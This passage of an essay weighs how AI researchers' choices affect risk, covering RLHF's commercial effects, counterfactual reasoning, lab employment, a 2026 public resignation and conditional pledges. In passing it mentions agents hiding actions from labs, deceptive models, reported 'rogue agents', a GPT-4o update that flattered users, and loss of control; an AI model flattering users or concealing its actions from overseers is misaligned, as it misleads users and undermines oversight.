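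His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as a step toward alignment. It made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots and so contributed to the product that set off the rush of 2023.

Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems before they have tried the basic solutions. He also thought RLHF had sped up the industry only a little, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. In his view, holding it back might only have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. He did not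 claim that all RLHF research was good for safety.

The second argument, about replaceability, reduces the credit as well as the blame. If others would soon have developed RLHF, Christiano did little harm by developing it first, but its direct benefits would also have arrived without him. His case then depends mostly on what safety researchers learned by having it early. Nielsen calls the essay thoughtful but unconvincing. He expects the pattern to repeat, with each new alignment technique making a more capable generation of systems fit to sell.

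Their disagreement is partly about quantities. In Gan's model, each month of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 8%. Suppose an alignment technique cuts the danger by 10% but brings every dangerous level forward by a month. The world loses a month of other safety research, but the danger is still about 2% lower. If the technique brings those levels forward by two months, the danger is about 7% higher than without it. Nobody has measured how much time RLHF saved the industry, so its overall effect on risk is still a matter of judgement.

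A researcher who is choosing a topic can ask a simpler question, which is whether a profit-seeking lab would fund the work anyway.

| Work | Would a profit-seeking lab fund it? |
|---|---|
| Stopping an agent from deleting customers' files | Yes, because customers would leave |
| Stopping agents from hiding their actions from the lab | Partly, because the lab is at risk too but bears only some of the harm |
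| Letting inspectors confirm that a rival has stopped a training run | Probably not, unless a law or agreement requires it |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA without exposing customers' secrets | No, because most of the benefit goes to other people |

Suppose one project is worth three times as much as another, but a lab would do 90% of the first without you and only 10% of the second. If the second project is worth 1, your contribution is worth 0.3 on the first and 0.9 on the second. Whether a lab would do the work without you rarely has a plain yes or no answer. Even if it wouldn't, the work may not be worth doing, because labs also decline to fund useless work. You can still contribute a lot to work a lab would have done anyway, if it would have started too late or done the work badly.

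Nielsen's own test is whether a person's work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society. The two tests can give different results. For example, research on detecting deceptive models might get no commercial funding and still help the labs most, because they have the models.

### Working inside a lab or outside it

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed there despite seeing the danger. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. If that is true and labs will keep building, there are good reasons to have worried people where they can study unreleased models and object to a release. The people who run Mechanize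 take part for a different reason, because they think full automation is both coming and desirable.

A worried researcher who leaves may also make a lab less careful. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are especially cautious. If 15 of them leave and the lab replaces all 15, but only one in ten of the replacements is cautious, the lab will have only 16 or 17 cautious researchers.

A company can ignore its staff, though, as OpenAI ignored its expert testers before it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. It can also fire them. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* mentions a report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. An OpenAI executive replied that she didn't know whether that was the reason and that company policy protects employees who report safety concerns. Nielsen sees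 a slower danger in how labs hire and reward people. Those who work on safety at a major lab tend to hold roughly the beliefs that the market rewards, and may take their pay and prestige as evidence that their work matters most. Owning shares in the company probably also makes it harder for them to conclude that it should slow down.

Researchers outside the labs can work on governance and defence that no lab has a commercial reason to fund, and they don't need an employer's permission to publish bad news. METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI in 2026 showed that outsiders can find serious faults, but the reviewers needed the company's cooperation and couldn't force it to fix anything. Nielsen admits that outside work often pays less, and he sees no complete path from it to a safe outcome.

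An outside job can also be easy to fill. If a nonprofit can fund exactly ten researchers and has many more good applicants, d is zero and the eleventh applicant would have done much the same work. A researcher who starts a neglected project, or persuades a new donor to pay for one, adds more than someone who takes a popular job.

### Leaving in public

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but according to Mint he said that "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race".

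He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, because someone who wanted to get rich or inflate the company's value would have waited. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His warning was about what pressure would do later, so it was not evidence of wrongdoing.

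The loss of Coxon's labour probably mattered little. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a large lab can usually find another one. But his post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Glover had supposed that a refusal could matter greatly if it came from someone like Bertrand Russell, but that most people would attract little interest. Coxon lacked Russell's prominence, yet his resignation reached far more people than Rotblat's secret one.

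The effects of the attention are harder to judge. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days after the resignation. But the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed politicians and labs in July, and some of this might have happened without Coxon. The link to the New York City Council is more direct. Its speaker asked Coxon to testify, and in October he told members he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. The council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch", so his testimony may have affected the debate, though a city has limited power over companies based elsewhere.

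Forlini objected that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon did suggest a direction in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish. He was hopeful that American labs could agree on the pace of development, and thought preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. This is more a request to other people than a plan, and it works only if enough of them respond.

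A public resignation is also hard to repeat, because Coxon can resign from Anthropic only once and the public will probably pay less attention to the tenth researcher who does the same. He also gave up whatever influence he had inside the company, although by his own account he had tried to use it.

### Acting together

Glover thought people often overlook spirals, his term for side effects that build on themselves. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and still fewer people buy it. Resignations could work similarly. If each resignation leads on average to half of another, one resignation results in a total of two, including the first. If each leads to a tenth of another, the total is only about 1.1.

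Researchers can make their promises to stop conditional instead of relying on one departure to prompt the next. Suppose 1,000 people work on frontier AI and 400 of them would each stop if the other 399 did too, but none would stop alone. They could sign a pledge that takes effect only at the 400th signature, so early signers would lose little if too few people signed. The pledge would also let them check whether enough others will join, which Rotblat's colleagues could not do when he had to hide his reasons for leaving.

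Mass departures are also harder to replace. If those 400 people left, with d still at 1 and s at 0.5, pay would rise by about 41% and the industry would still be short of 289 workers. With s at 4, pay would rise by 11% and the shortage would be 97. At first the shortage would be much closer to 400, because labs can't recruit and train that many people in a few weeks. A short stoppage could therefore have more force than its lasting effect on the workforce suggests.

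Staff who united behind a letter in 2023 quickly helped restore Sam Altman, but they had job offers from Microsoft and shares to protect. Researchers who stopped work to slow AI down would put the value of their own shares at risk, and rivals would have little reason to hire them. The employees' letter of July 2026 avoided that problem only because it didn't commit its signers to do anything.

Scientists have together given up a line of research that seemed too dangerous. Some biologists had been working toward mirror bacteria, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Others feared that immune systems would fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and wipe out many species. According to Nielsen, many of the scientists involved helped publish an explanation of the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly abandoned the work. They had pursued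 it largely out of curiosity, so they had much less money to give up than AI researchers would, and no employer was ready to replace them immediately.
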